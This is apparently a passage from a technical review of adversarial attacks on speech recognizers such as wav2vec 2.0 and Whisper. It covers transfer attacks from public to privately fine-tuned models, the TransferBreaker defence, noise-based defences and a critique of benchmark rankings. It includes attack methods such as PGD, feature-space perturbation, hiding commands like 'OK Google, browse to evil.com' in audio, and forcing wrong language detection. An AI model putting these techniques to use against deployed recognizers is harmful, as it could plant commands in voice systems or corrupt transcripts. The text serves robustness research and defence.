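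In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted a recording's features with WavLM Large, used gradients from Whisper-small to alter them by at most 10% of their overall size, and converted the result back into audio with a neural vocoder. This audio produced a word error rate of 39.8% in a HuBERT recognizer and 42.1% in a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer, while most attacks that added noise to the waveform had little effect on either.

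The result fits the idea that self-supervised features capture something that many recognizers rely on. But the vocoder regenerates the whole recording, so its own flaws can also cause errors, and a perturbation measured as 10% of the features' size cannot be converted into an SNR. A tester who uses this attack should first pass unaltered features through the vocoder and count the resulting errors.

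Given these results, one failed transfer attempt proves little. A serious test of a private recognizer uses at least two surrogates with the same kind of pretraining as the recognizer, confirms that each perturbation works on the surrogates, and includes random noise at the same SNR as a control. The target transcripts should range from a small change, such as one added word, to a completely new sentence. Failure on even the small changes is stronger evidence that the recognizer is robust than failure on a full sentence.

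### Why self-supervised image models can look more robust

Research on images seems to point the other way. In 2025, Çağatan and colleagues compared seven self-supervised image models with a supervised one, mostly using the same convolutional network, ResNet-50. They attacked each model in several ways, both with perturbations computed for individual images and with a single perturbation added to every image, and averaged the results. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the accuracies were:

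| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 46% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 48% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 49% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 53% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 55% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 55% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 57% |

Five of the seven self-supervised models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the supervised one, so Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models are generally more robust. But only four of the seven were more accurate than the supervised model under attack. SimCLR was less accurate, and it lost a smaller share because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with. The self-supervised models also differed more from one another than from the supervised model. For example, MoCoV1, an early version of MoCoV3, lost 71%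 of its accuracy.

The advantage also depends on what happens after pretraining. It carried over to other classification datasets when only a linear head was trained on frozen features, but narrowed considerably after fine-tuning. In segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, all the models lost between 73% and 78%. In a separate test that used frozen features and a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, the supervised model lost 53% and every self-supervised model lost more.

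These results are compatible with those of Olivier and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Çağatan and colleagues mainly test how well each model withstands attacks crafted on that same model, while Olivier and colleagues test whether a perturbation crafted on one model also works on another.

A model can be vulnerable to direct attacks but resistant to transferred ones, or the reverse. Attacks on DeepSpeech recognizers succeed almost every time when the attacker has the weights, but perturbations computed on one model don't work against a separately trained copy. Conversely, pretraining could make every encoder somewhat harder to attack directly while giving them all the same remaining weaknesses. An attacker who found one of these weaknesses in a public model could then exploit it in many private ones.

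The tasks also differ, since an image classifier chooses one label and a speech recognizer outputs a sequence. In the small recognizers of Abdullah and colleagues, replacing the sequence of outputs with a single label raised targeted transfer from 42% to 99%. Targeted perturbations may therefore transfer between image classifiers even without self-supervised pretraining, which leaves little room for pretraining to increase transfer. In speech recognition, transfer without pretraining is near zero, so any increase is easy to see.

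Researchers could repeat the image comparison for speech by attacking pretrained recognizers and equally accurate ones trained from scratch, using each model's own gradients and the same SNRs. If the pretrained recognizers were more robust to these direct attacks but still more vulnerable to attacks transferred from a surrogate, a company that keeps its weights secret would have less reason to choose them than one that publishes its weights.

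## Fine-tuning a public model without inheriting its weaknesses

A company that fine-tunes a public speech recognizer on its own recordings often relies on keeping the new weights secret for security. An attacker can still compute perturbations on the public model, which is much closer to the private one than a separately pretrained encoder would be. Nafez and colleagues measured how well attacks on the public model transfer to private versions of it, and proposed a fine-tuning method, TransferBreaker, that prevents much of the damage.

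### How much of the attack survives fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned four public models, each on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. Two are self-supervised encoders with a CTC output: wav2vec 2.0 Large XLSR, with about 300 million parameters and coverage of 53 languages, and MMS-1B, with about a billion parameters and coverage of more than 1,000. The other two are Whisper Medium and Whisper Large-v3 Turbo. The attacker ran 50 steps of the researchers' PGD variant on the public model, at an SNR of 27 dB, and gave the perturbed files to the private, fine-tuned model.

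Averaged over all twelve combinations of model and language, the attack raised the private recognizers' WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. The self-supervised models did no better than the average:

| Model | Language | Private, clean | Private, attacked | Public, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | Polish | 12.2% | 86.2% | 102.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | Portuguese | 19.8% | 109.9% | 117.2% |
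| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | Arabic | 22.9% | 105.1% | 124.9% |
| MMS-1B | Polish | 8.9% | 84.0% | 104.7% |
| MMS-1B | Portuguese | 14.2% | 97.9% | 171.0% |
| MMS-1B | Arabic | 24.7% | 97.3% | 136.4% |

In five of the six rows, the private recognizer's WER under attack was at least 70% of the public model's. Several WERs exceed 100% because an attacked CTC recognizer tends to break one word into several malformed pieces, and each extra piece counts as an insertion.

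The attack raised the WER of the private Polish wav2vec 2.0 recognizer by 74 points, while babble at 15 dB, which has about 16 times the attack's energy, raised it by 10, so ordinary noise doesn't explain the damage. Listeners might still notice the perturbation, which Nafez and colleagues describe as a steady hiss that may be faintly audible in pauses.

The public wav2vec 2.0 model could already transcribe the Polish test speech with a WER of 18.8% before any further fine-tuning, so the attacker could target its CTC loss directly. If a company starts from a bare encoder and adds its own letter layer, the attacker has to target representation drift or train a substitute layer first, so the figures above may overstate the risk.

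Fine-tuning on more data barely improved robustness. In an appendix, Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper Medium on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Clean WER improved steadily, but between 30 and 1,000 hours WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%. They conclude that the vulnerability is fundamental and doesn't come from a lack of data. But they made only one pass over the data, which may leave the weights close to their starting point, so the experiment doesn't show what longer or more aggressive fine-tuning would do.

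Researchers have found the same problem outside speech recognition. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that shared pretraining strongly affects how well attacks transfer between detectors. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes attacks that transfer from public encoders of EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) to private models built on those encoders.

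### Choosing what to train against

The obvious defence is ordinary adversarial training during fine-tuning, with perturbations computed on the private model as it trains. This prepares the model for an attacker who has the private weights, so it should also help against one who has only the public model. Adversarial training lowered the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%, but raised the clean WER from 16.4% to 20.3%. Training twice as long made little difference. For Polish wav2vec 2.0, the WER under attack fell from 33.7% to 31.4%.

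The alternative is to compute the training perturbations on the frozen public model, as the attacker would. A simplified calculation shows why this is an easier problem. Let g_t be the gradient of the private model's loss with respect to the audio, and g_b the public model's. For a small perturbation δ, the private model's loss rises by approximately

L_t(x + δ) − L_t(x) ≈ g_t · δ

Suppose the budget limits the total size of δ to ε. An attacker with the private weights points δ along g_t and raises the loss by ε‖g_t‖. An attacker with only the public model points it along g_b, which raises the private model's loss by

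ε · (g_t · g_b) / ‖g_b‖ = ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, likewise found that transfer depends on the size of the target's gradients and how well the surrogate's gradients align with them.

Ordinary adversarial training has to make ‖g_t‖ small, which reduces the model's sensitivity in every direction. A small g_t · g_b is enough to stop an attacker who has only the public model, and training can achieve that by turning g_t away from g_b without shrinking it. For example, if a recording has just two samples, g_t = (3, 4), and g_b points the same way, an attacker with the public model and one with the private weights can each raise the loss by 5ε. If training turns g_t to (4, −3), the attacker with the public model can no longer raise the loss, but the one with the private weights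 can still raise it by 5ε.

Real attacks take many steps and limit the change to each audio sample separately, so the defence has to cover more than one direction per recording. The approximation is also less accurate for larger perturbations. Nafez and colleagues use the same kind of approximation and argue that it captures most of the effect at 27 dB.

Freezing the public model also lets the defender compute its perturbations once and use them as extra training data. Because these perturbations stay fixed during training, the private model can't learn to make the attack weaker. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that image classifiers trained on single-step attacks against themselves learned to weaken those attacks, and proposed adding perturbations from other, fixed models.

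Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, trained image classifiers only on attacks from a few public models. On CIFAR-10, their classifier kept 88.6% accuracy under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks, and its clean accuracy was 0.2 points below an undefended model's. PGD with the classifier's own weights reduced its accuracy to 0%, which fits the two-sample example. Training against public models can therefore leave a classifier completely open to an attacker who obtains its weights.

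### Two additions to the basic defence

TransferBreaker adds two things to training on the public model's perturbations. The first pulls the private encoder's features for attacked audio towards the public encoder's features for the clean version of the same recording. The training loss becomes

L_t(x) + 4 · L_t(x + δ) + 2.5 · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖² / d

Here h_t and h_b are the outputs of the private and public encoders, and d is the number of values compared. A perturbation that barely moves the features should cause fewer errors. The fixed target also prevents the private encoder from learning to give every recording the same features. For Polish wav2vec 2.0, the WER under attack was 26.5% without this term, 25.9% with the private model's own clean features as the target, and 24.8% with the public model's.

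Nafez and colleagues estimate the squared distance that the perturbation moves the features. The feature term cut this estimate from 5,041 to 529, so the distance itself shrank by about two thirds, but the WER fell by less than two points. Much of the movement that the term removed probably had little effect on the transcript, which is another reason not to judge a defence by representation drift.

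The second addition prepares the model for an attacker who knows about the defence and trains a similar model. Perturbations from that model work only if they exploit a weakness that the two models share. Nafez and colleagues therefore compute some training perturbations on the public and the private model together. At a fraction s of the way through the attack, the step follows

g = (1 − s/2) · g_b / ‖g_b‖₁ + (s/2) · g_t / ‖g_t‖₁

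where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, which puts the two gradients on the same scale. In a ten-step attack, the private model's share grows from 5% to 50%. Each training step uses either a mixed perturbation or one from the public model alone, chosen at random with equal probability.

### What the defences cost

The results for wav2vec 2.0 on Polish show how the options compare. The attacker here has only the public model.

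| Training of the private recognizer | Clean WER | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No further training (the public model itself) | 18.8% | 102.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2% | 86.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 17.3% | 33.7% |
| Public model's perturbations | 15.9% | 24.0% |
| Public model's perturbations and feature term | 16.1% | 22.5% |
| Public model's and mixed perturbations | 16.4% | 26.5% |
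| TransferBreaker (all three parts) | 16.8% | 24.8% |

Training on the public model's perturbations beats ordinary adversarial training on both measures. Adding the feature term gives the best result under this attack. Using the mixed perturbations makes the result slightly worse, because part of the training then prepares the model for a different attacker.

Every defence loses much of the accuracy that fine-tuning gained on clean speech. The worst case among the self-supervised models is Polish wav2vec 2.0, where ordinary fine-tuning improved the clean WER by 6.6 points and TransferBreaker loses 4.6 of them, leaving a recognizer only two points better than the public model. Averaged over both models and all three languages, TransferBreaker loses about two fifths of the gain.

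Whether TransferBreaker is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. It adds 4.6 errors per 100 words on clean Polish speech and prevents 61.4 on attacked speech. If all errors matter equally, it reduces the total only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the recordings. If the attacked recordings matter far more than the rest, as evidence in a fraud case might, a company could justify using it at a much lower attack rate.

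The defense's accuracy penalty on clean audio may also disappear on poor audio. With babble at 15 dB, the defended Polish wav2vec 2.0 recognizer had a WER of 20.7%, compared with 22.6% for the ordinarily fine-tuned one. After compression with a mobile-phone codec, the figures were 25.1% and 29.1%. A company that mostly transcribes phone calls might therefore lose no accuracy, but should test this on its own recordings.

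TransferBreaker needs a modest amount of computing time. On one consumer graphics card, wav2vec 2.0 took about 8 minutes per pass through the 30 hours of Polish with ordinary fine-tuning, an hour with ordinary adversarial training and 1.8 hours with TransferBreaker. TransferBreaker's four passes therefore take about seven hours.

Cleaning the audio before recognition avoids retraining, but it worked much less well than TransferBreaker. Nafez and colleagues tested two cleaning methods with a fine-tuned Whisper Medium on Polish. A standard speech denoiser left the WER under attack at 64.2%. A diffusion model, which adds noise to the audio and then removes it, lowered it to 51.8% but raised the clean WER from 9.6% to 23.1%. TransferBreaker reached 24.2% under attack and 12.0% on clean speech.

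### When the attacker copies the defence

So far the attacker has used the public model as it is. Nafez and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who applies TransferBreaker to the same public model, using a collection of audiobook recordings, and computes perturbations on the resulting surrogate. They ran this test for Polish and Portuguese. On wav2vec 2.0, they also tried a surrogate trained on the same recordings as the private model, with only the random seed changed, and an attacker with the private weights. All the recognizers in the table use TransferBreaker:

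| What the attacker uses | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese | MMS-1B, Polish | MMS-1B, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public model | 24.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 23.1% |
| A defended surrogate, other data | 40.7% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 42.8% |
| A defended surrogate, same data | 45.2% | 53.4% | – | – |
| The private weights | 54.5% | 61.0% | – | – |

With a surrogate trained on other data, the WER on the two self-supervised models returns to between 37% and 49%. The gradient argument suggests why. The defence turns the private model's gradient away from the public model's, but the same training probably turns the surrogate's gradient in a similar direction, so the gradients of the two defended models end up aligned. A 2017 theorem by Tramèr and colleagues has the same limit. It bounds the error of a model trained on fixed attackers only if future attackers are not much stronger,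 on average, than those it trained against.

An attacker can train a surrogate with public recordings in the right language and the same seven hours on a consumer graphics card that the defender needs. Sitawarin and colleagues left this attacker out of their main threat model on the grounds that training a surrogate may take too much expertise or data, but that assumption is weak here. Combining six snapshots from the surrogate's training gained the attacker only about two more points on Polish, so a single surrogate already provides most of the advantage.

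The mixed perturbations help most against this attacker. For Polish wav2vec 2.0, training only on the public model's perturbations gave a WER of 54.2% under the surrogate attack. Adding the mixed perturbations reduced it to 42.5%, and then adding the feature term reduced it to 40.7%. The improvement justifies the slightly worse result against attacks from the public model if a defender expects attackers to train surrogates.

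TransferBreaker's lead over ordinary adversarial training nearly disappears in these harder tests. Against attacks from the public model, it was 15 points better across all twelve combinations (27.8% versus 42.8%). Against surrogates, it averaged 43.1% versus 45.0% over the six combinations tested. Against an attacker with the private weights, the two methods were within 0.6 points. Because of the cost, Nafez and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs, so a two-point difference may be due to chance. Against a capable attacker, TransferBreaker's main advantage over ordinary adversarial training is a lower clean WER.

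### What a defender may claim

A company that has run these tests can claim that its recognizer makes far fewer errors on digital perturbations computed on the public model it came from, at the SNR it tested. If it has also attacked its recognizer through a defended surrogate, it can claim partial protection against attackers who know the defence, though the self-supervised models still get roughly two words in five wrong under such attacks. Both claims should come with the clean WER of an undefended model fine-tuned on the same data, because comparing the defended recognizer with the public model hides most of the increase in clean WER caused by the defence.

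Keeping the weights secret doesn't justify claiming that a fine-tuned model is protected. A low WER under one transfer attack doesn't establish robustness either, since *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* points out that a poorly matched surrogate can produce the same result. The same study found that keeping the model and its data secret isn't enough against attackers who can probe the target. Nafez and colleagues tested only attackers who send no queries, so a company with a public transcription service needs a separate test with queries.

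Robustness claims should also name the type of perturbation. Liao and colleagues also attacked four adversarially trained versions of Whisper Small by altering speech features and converting them back into audio. PGD noise computed on the undefended model gave these versions a WER of only 8 to 10%, but the altered features gave 67 to 71%. Without the attack loss, the WER was 6.6%, so the conversion itself did not cause the increase. Human listeners transcribed the attacked audio with a WER of 5.5%. The study didn't test TransferBreaker, but it also trains on small changes to the waveform, so there is no reason to assume that it would stop this attack.

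Nafez and colleagues also did not test targeted attacks, which plant a command chosen by the attacker. They argue that a guarantee against every untargeted attack would also rule out targeted ones, but they offer no such guarantee. A recognizer that gets 60% of the words right on average under an untargeted attack may still output an attacker's short command on some recordings. To claim that its recognizer resists planted commands, a company would have to compute targeted perturbations on a defended surrogate and count how often the recognizer outputs the whole command.

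## Comparing self-supervised encoders with Whisper

*Speech Robust Bench* is the source most often quoted on whether self-supervised encoders or Whisper are harder to attack. It lists as a takeaway that "Wav2Vec models are most robust to adversarial attacks", but the attacks on wav2vec 2.0 were probably too weak to support that ranking, which also depends heavily on the recordings and attack used.

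### Why the two families are hard to compare

LibriSpeech, the usual test set, favours the self-supervised recognizers because most of them were fine-tuned on its training recordings. In *Speech Robust Bench*, wav2vec 2.0 Large had a clean WER of 3.0% on LibriSpeech, compared with 3.9% for Whisper Large-v2. Whisper did better on TEDLIUM, a collection of TED talks, with 12.0% compared with 16.5% for wav2vec 2.0.

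Whisper's versions range from 39 million to 1,550 million parameters, and the small ones are much easier to attack than the large ones. A comparison between Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 can therefore favor either model, depending on which versions the tester picks.

The same disturbance can cause different numbers of errors depending on the decoder. A wrong letter in a CTC transcript doesn't affect the letters that follow, but Whisper predicts each token from the previous ones, so one wrong token can cause more errors in the rest of the sentence.

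The hardest part of the comparison is making the attacks equally strong. Each model family needs its own loss, and a weak attack makes the family it targets look robust. Measuring representation drift doesn't solve this, because tests by Kovalev and Manocha showed that the distances have no common scale across encoders.

### How easily Whisper fails

Soon after Whisper's release, Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked every size of the model using access to its weights. They ran 200 steps of PGD on 75 LibriSpeech recordings. For comparison, they also attacked a 165-million-parameter transformer trained only on LibriSpeech, without self-supervised pretraining. The table shows results for the multilingual Whisper models, and its last column gives results under white noise as loud as the speech.

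| Recognizer | Clean WER | PGD at 40 dB | PGD at 35 dB | White noise at 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 5.8% | 96.1% | 103% | 93.2% |
| Whisper Base | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% | 77.9% |
| Whisper Small | 2.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 52.0% |
| Whisper Medium | 1.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 36.5% |
| Whisper Large | 1.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| LibriSpeech transformer | 2.4% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 89.1% |

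Whisper Small, the Whisper model closest in size to the LibriSpeech transformer, performed almost exactly as badly under attack but far better under white noise. Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's large, varied training set gave it no extra protection against untargeted attacks. An adversarial perturbation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, with a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy, degraded Whisper Large about as much as white noise with the same energy as the speech.

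The larger models resisted attacks better, but it is unclear how much of that is real robustness. In Olivier and Raj's earlier comparison of architectures, encoder-decoder models also looked harder to attack with PGD than encoders alone. They suspected that the extra depth was only obstructing the gradients, because Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded against the encoder-decoder transformer every time.

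Targeted attacks on Whisper took more work. Carlini and Wagner's attack worked poorly until Olivier and Raj noticed that the first token was especially hard to change and doubled its weight in the loss. After up to 2,000 steps, the modified attack made the English-only models transcribe "OK Google, browse to evil.com" for 13 to 17 of the 17 recordings, and the multilingual models for 9 to 14.

With 17 recordings, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way. The loudness of the attacks is also unclear. Olivier and Raj state that they counted only attacks with an SNR above 30 dB as successful, but the average SNR they list is 29.5 dB for Whisper Medium and 26.6 dB for Whisper Large, so some of the counted attacks must have been louder than this limit allows.

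Multilingual Whisper looks somewhat harder to control than wav2vec 2.0, since their earlier targeted attack on wav2vec 2.0 succeeded on every recording. But that attack ran for 5,000 steps and used whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the correct transcript, which is probably easier than using one fixed sentence.

Multilingual Whisper also has a weakness that single-language recognizers lack. Unless the operator sets the language, the model first detects it, and an attacker can target that step. Thirty steps of PGD at 45 dB were enough to make Whisper Medium pick the wrong language. On Common Voice recordings, the WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data, and to 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. An operator who knows the language can prevent this attack by setting it in advance.

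### Adding noise as a defence

Because Whisper tolerates random noise so well, Olivier and Raj tried a defence called randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the audio before recognition. The noise drowns part of the perturbation, and the full version of the method comes with a mathematical guarantee against perturbations below a certain total energy. They tested it on Whisper Base with two noise levels, given as the standard deviation σ:

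| Defence | Clean WER | PGD at 40 dB | PGD at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The weaker noise was better in every column. It prevents about 55 errors per 100 words on audio attacked at 35 dB and adds about 6 on clean audio. If all errors matter equally, it is worth adding only when attackers alter more than about a tenth of the recordings. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, this noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB. It is plainly audible at that level, which explains why it adds so many errors on clean speech.

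The figures under attack may also be too favourable. A strong attack on a randomized defence averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise. Olivier and Raj describe their attack only as PGD, so they may not have done this. Smoothing would probably reduce clean accuracy even more for a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer than for Whisper, since white noise hurts wav2vec 2.0 far more.

### What Speech Robust Bench measured

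Raj later helped build *Speech Robust Bench*, which tests recognizers on 114 kinds of corruption, including background noise, echo, accents, special effects and two kinds of attack. For everything except the attacks, the researchers divide the rise in WER by an estimate of how much the corruption degrades the sound, so errors on lightly corrupted audio count for more. On that scale, Whisper Large-v2 was the most robust English recognizer tested, averaging 13.0, while wav2vec 2.0 Large averaged 42.4. Wav2vec 2.0 Large did particularly badly on accented speech (60.6, compared with 11.2 for Whisper).

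The recognizers ranked in a different order under attack. One attack runs PGD separately on each recording, at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. The other uses a separate set of recordings to find a single perturbation, which it adds to every test recording at the same four levels. The table shows the rise in each recognizer's WER, in percentage points, averaged over the four levels. The last two columns average LibriSpeech and TEDLIUM. The self-trained wav2vec 2.0 was also trained on machine-generated transcripts.

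| Recognizer | Own perturbation, LibriSpeech | Own perturbation, TEDLIUM | Own perturbation, average | Single perturbation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 44.3 | 17.9 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| HuBERT X-Large | 54.4 | 19.1 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | 58.0 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 7.0 |
| MMS-1B | 44.6 | 53.1 | 48.9 | 3.1 |
| Whisper Large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
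| Whisper Medium | 51.9 | 61.3 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Whisper Small | 71.1 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 5.3 |
| Whisper Base | 96.7 | 80.3 | 88.5 | 2.7 |

When each recording had its own perturbation, wav2vec 2.0 Large lost the least accuracy on average, and the claim about wav2vec models is based on this result. But it did no better than Whisper Large-v2 on LibriSpeech. Its whole lead comes from TEDLIUM, where it lost less than a third as much accuracy as Whisper Large-v2. The researchers note that most wav2vec models were harder to attack on TEDLIUM and that the opposite was true of Whisper, but they don't explain why.

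Self-supervised pretraining does not seem to have helped either. The winning wav2vec 2.0 Large was trained on only 960 hours of audio. The wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models pretrained on 60,000 hours or more each lost between 50 and 61 points on LibriSpeech, more than it did.

When the same perturbation was applied to every recording, Whisper Base and MMS-1B lost the least accuracy. The researchers name Whisper Small as one of the three most robust models, but Whisper Medium ranks ahead of it in their appendix. They suggest that smaller Whisper models resist such perturbations better, yet Whisper Tiny lost 22.5 points on LibriSpeech. MMS-1B has a WER of 22.8% on clean audio, so its small loss doesn't mean it recognizes speech well under attack.

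Whisper's robustness here may also reflect the choice of attack. Olivier and Raj computed a single perturbation, at about 40 dB, that made Whisper Medium detect the wrong language in unseen recordings. It raised the WER by 20 to 40 points, several times the 3.7 points in the benchmark, whose perturbations were at least as loud. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the recordings came from Common Voice in several languages, but they show that an attack on the transcript alone can miss Whisper's weakest point.

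### The Spanish results

The benchmark's researchers describe the Spanish results as similar to the English ones, with wav2vec models generally more robust than Whisper. The recognizer that lost the least was a wav2vec 2.0 Base model, but it already got a quarter of the words wrong on clean speech:

| Spanish recognizer | Clean WER | Rise, own perturbation | Rise, single perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
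| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 25.7% | 33.8 | 10.0 |
| MMS-1B | 15.7% | 53.8 | 7.4 |
| Whisper Large-v2 | 5.8% | 65.0 | 13.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 6.8% | 71.0 | 33.9 |
| Whisper Base | 14.8% | 159.5 | 19.5 |

The fairest comparison is between Whisper Large-v2 and wav2vec 2.0 XLSR, which have similar clean WERs. Whisper lost less accuracy under both attacks, and much less under the single perturbation. Counting only the rise in WER favors recognizers that were already inaccurate, because they have fewer correct words to lose. Adding the clean WER back narrows wav2vec 2.0 Base's lead over Whisper Large-v2 from 31 points to 11.

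### Was the attack on wav2vec 2.0 strong enough?

*Speech Robust Bench* uses the PGD code that Olivier and Raj released with their earlier study, and maximizes each recognizer's training loss, which is CTC for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The paper does not state the number of steps or report any restarts, attacks on the features or targeted attacks. It averages over four SNRs, two of which (10 and 20 dB) allow noise that a listener would usually hear.

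The CTC loss is a questionable guide for an attack because of how its gradient behaves. Let u be the score that the recognizer gives symbol k at frame t, before the scores become probabilities. The gradient is

∂L_CTC / ∂u_t(k) = p_t(k) − γ_t(k)

Here p is the probability the recognizer gives the symbol, and γ is the probability that the symbol falls on that frame if the transcript is correct. Suppose the correct letter must fall on a certain frame, so that γ = 1. If the recognizer gives it a probability of 0.99, the gradient is −0.01. If the attack has already pushed the probability down to 0.01, the gradient is −0.99, about a hundred times larger. The attack's gradient therefore comes mostly from letters that are already wrong, and little of it from those that are still right.

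Whisper's cross-entropy loss has the same flaw, since its gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. But because the models decode differently, an attack that concentrates on a few tokens can still ruin Whisper's whole transcript, while a CTC recognizer still transcribes the rest of the sentence. This would make the same kind of attack look weaker on wav2vec 2.0, though nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly.

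The CTC loss can't be the only reason for wav2vec 2.0's lead. The CTC version of Nvidia's Parakeet recognizer lost 71.2 points in the benchmark, slightly more than the 69.1 points lost by a sister model without a CTC output.

Other attacks on wav2vec 2.0 show how much a loss-based attack can underestimate the model's vulnerability. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues raised the WER ten times as much at 20 dB by attacking the features instead of the CTC loss. Olivier and Raj assumed an attacker who had only the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 Base encoder, without a letter layer. Five hundred steps of PGD on the distance between clean and perturbed features raised the WER of a recognizer fine-tuned from that encoder to 48.8% at 30 dB and 96.4% at 20 dB.

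One result does favour wav2vec 2.0. In the same study, Olivier and Raj ran a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of perturbations by trial and error. At about 20 dB, it raised WER by 7 to 13 points for the wav2vec 2.0 recognizers and by 15 to 20 points for recognizers without self-supervised pretraining. Obstructed gradients can't explain this gap, because the algorithm doesn't use gradients. But the attack was weak on every model, and the comparison didn't include Whisper.

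The benchmark's attack on Whisper may have been too weak as well. Olivier and Raj reached a WER of 34.1% on Whisper Large at 40 dB and 45.3% at 35 dB. A perturbation quiet enough for 35 dB is also allowed at 30, 20 and 10 dB, so an equally good attack should average at least 42.5% over the benchmark's four levels. The benchmark's average on LibriSpeech was 47.5%, only 5 points higher, although the perturbation allowed at 10 dB can have almost 18 times the amplitude of the one allowed at 35 dB. The two tests used different numbers of recordings and possibly different versions of the model, so this is only a rough check.

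### White-box comparisons from 2026

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) come closest to a matched comparison in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. They attacked Whisper Base (74 million parameters) and wav2vec 2.0 Base (95 million) on the same 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, using 100 steps of PGD without restarts. The attacks used the cross-entropy loss for Whisper and the CTC loss for wav2vec 2.0.

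They scaled each recording to a peak of 1 and capped the change to each sample. The SNRs in the table are approximate, calculated by assuming that the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of a tenth of its peak and that the perturbation reaches the cap at every sample.

| Cap on each sample | Approximate SNR | Whisper Base | wav2vec 2.0 Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | – | 5.3% | 3.9% |
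| 0.001 | 40 dB | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 26 dB | 76.8% | 17.4% |
| 0.01 | 20 dB | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.02 | 14 dB | 95.5% | 34.1% |

Random noise under the same caps left both recognizers below 6.2%. That noise has only a third of the energy of a perturbation that reaches the cap everywhere, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap in results.

The table probably overstates wav2vec 2.0's robustness, which appears much greater than Whisper's. Wav2vec 2.0's figure is 23.2% at about 20 dB, but Olivier and Raj's attack on the bare encoder reached 96.4% at that level. Prescott and colleagues wanted a baseline for a defence, not a ranking of the two families, and their results mostly show that 100 steps on the CTC loss are not enough for wav2vec 2.0.

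Their main experiment is another case in which a weak attack gave the appearance of robustness. They passed the audio through a neural codec, which compresses sound into discrete codes and rebuilds it, to try to remove the perturbation. Rounding to codes blocks gradients, so a standard adaptive attack computes them as if the codec left the audio unchanged.

With a cap of 0.005, that attack gave Whisper a WER of only 7.1% when the audio first passed through the EnCodec codec. A plain attack that ignored the codec had reached 10.5% with a cap of 0.001. When Prescott and colleagues replaced the hard rounding with a smooth approximation to compute gradients, the WER rose substantially, and the codec settings that had looked best lost most of their advantage.

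The other recent comparison comes from Nafez and colleagues, who also tested their PGD variant, at 27 dB, on the public models themselves. All four models had a WER above 100% in all three languages. The averages were 115% for wav2vec 2.0 XLSR, 137% for MMS-1B, 143% for Whisper Medium and 148% for Whisper Large-v3 Turbo.

The character error rates differ more, ranging from 55% to 67% for wav2vec 2.0 XLSR and from 79% to 89% for the two Whisper models. The Whisper rates are about what one would get by comparing unrelated sentences. Some correct letters therefore survived in wav2vec 2.0's output, but almost no complete words did. This fits the idea that errors in a CTC recognizer stay local, but it would not help a user who needs a readable transcript.

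A fair white-box comparison would attack both the training loss and the features of each recognizer, use models of similar size and clean WER, and include speech that neither family was fine-tuned on. No published comparison does all of this.

### Why the transfer results don't contradict the benchmark

Olivier and colleagues found that self-supervised recognizers were the easiest to control with perturbations computed on other models, while *Speech Robust Bench* ranks wav2vec 2.0 as the hardest to attack. Both can be true because the benchmark computes every perturbation on the recognizer being tested, while Olivier and colleagues computed theirs on a related model.

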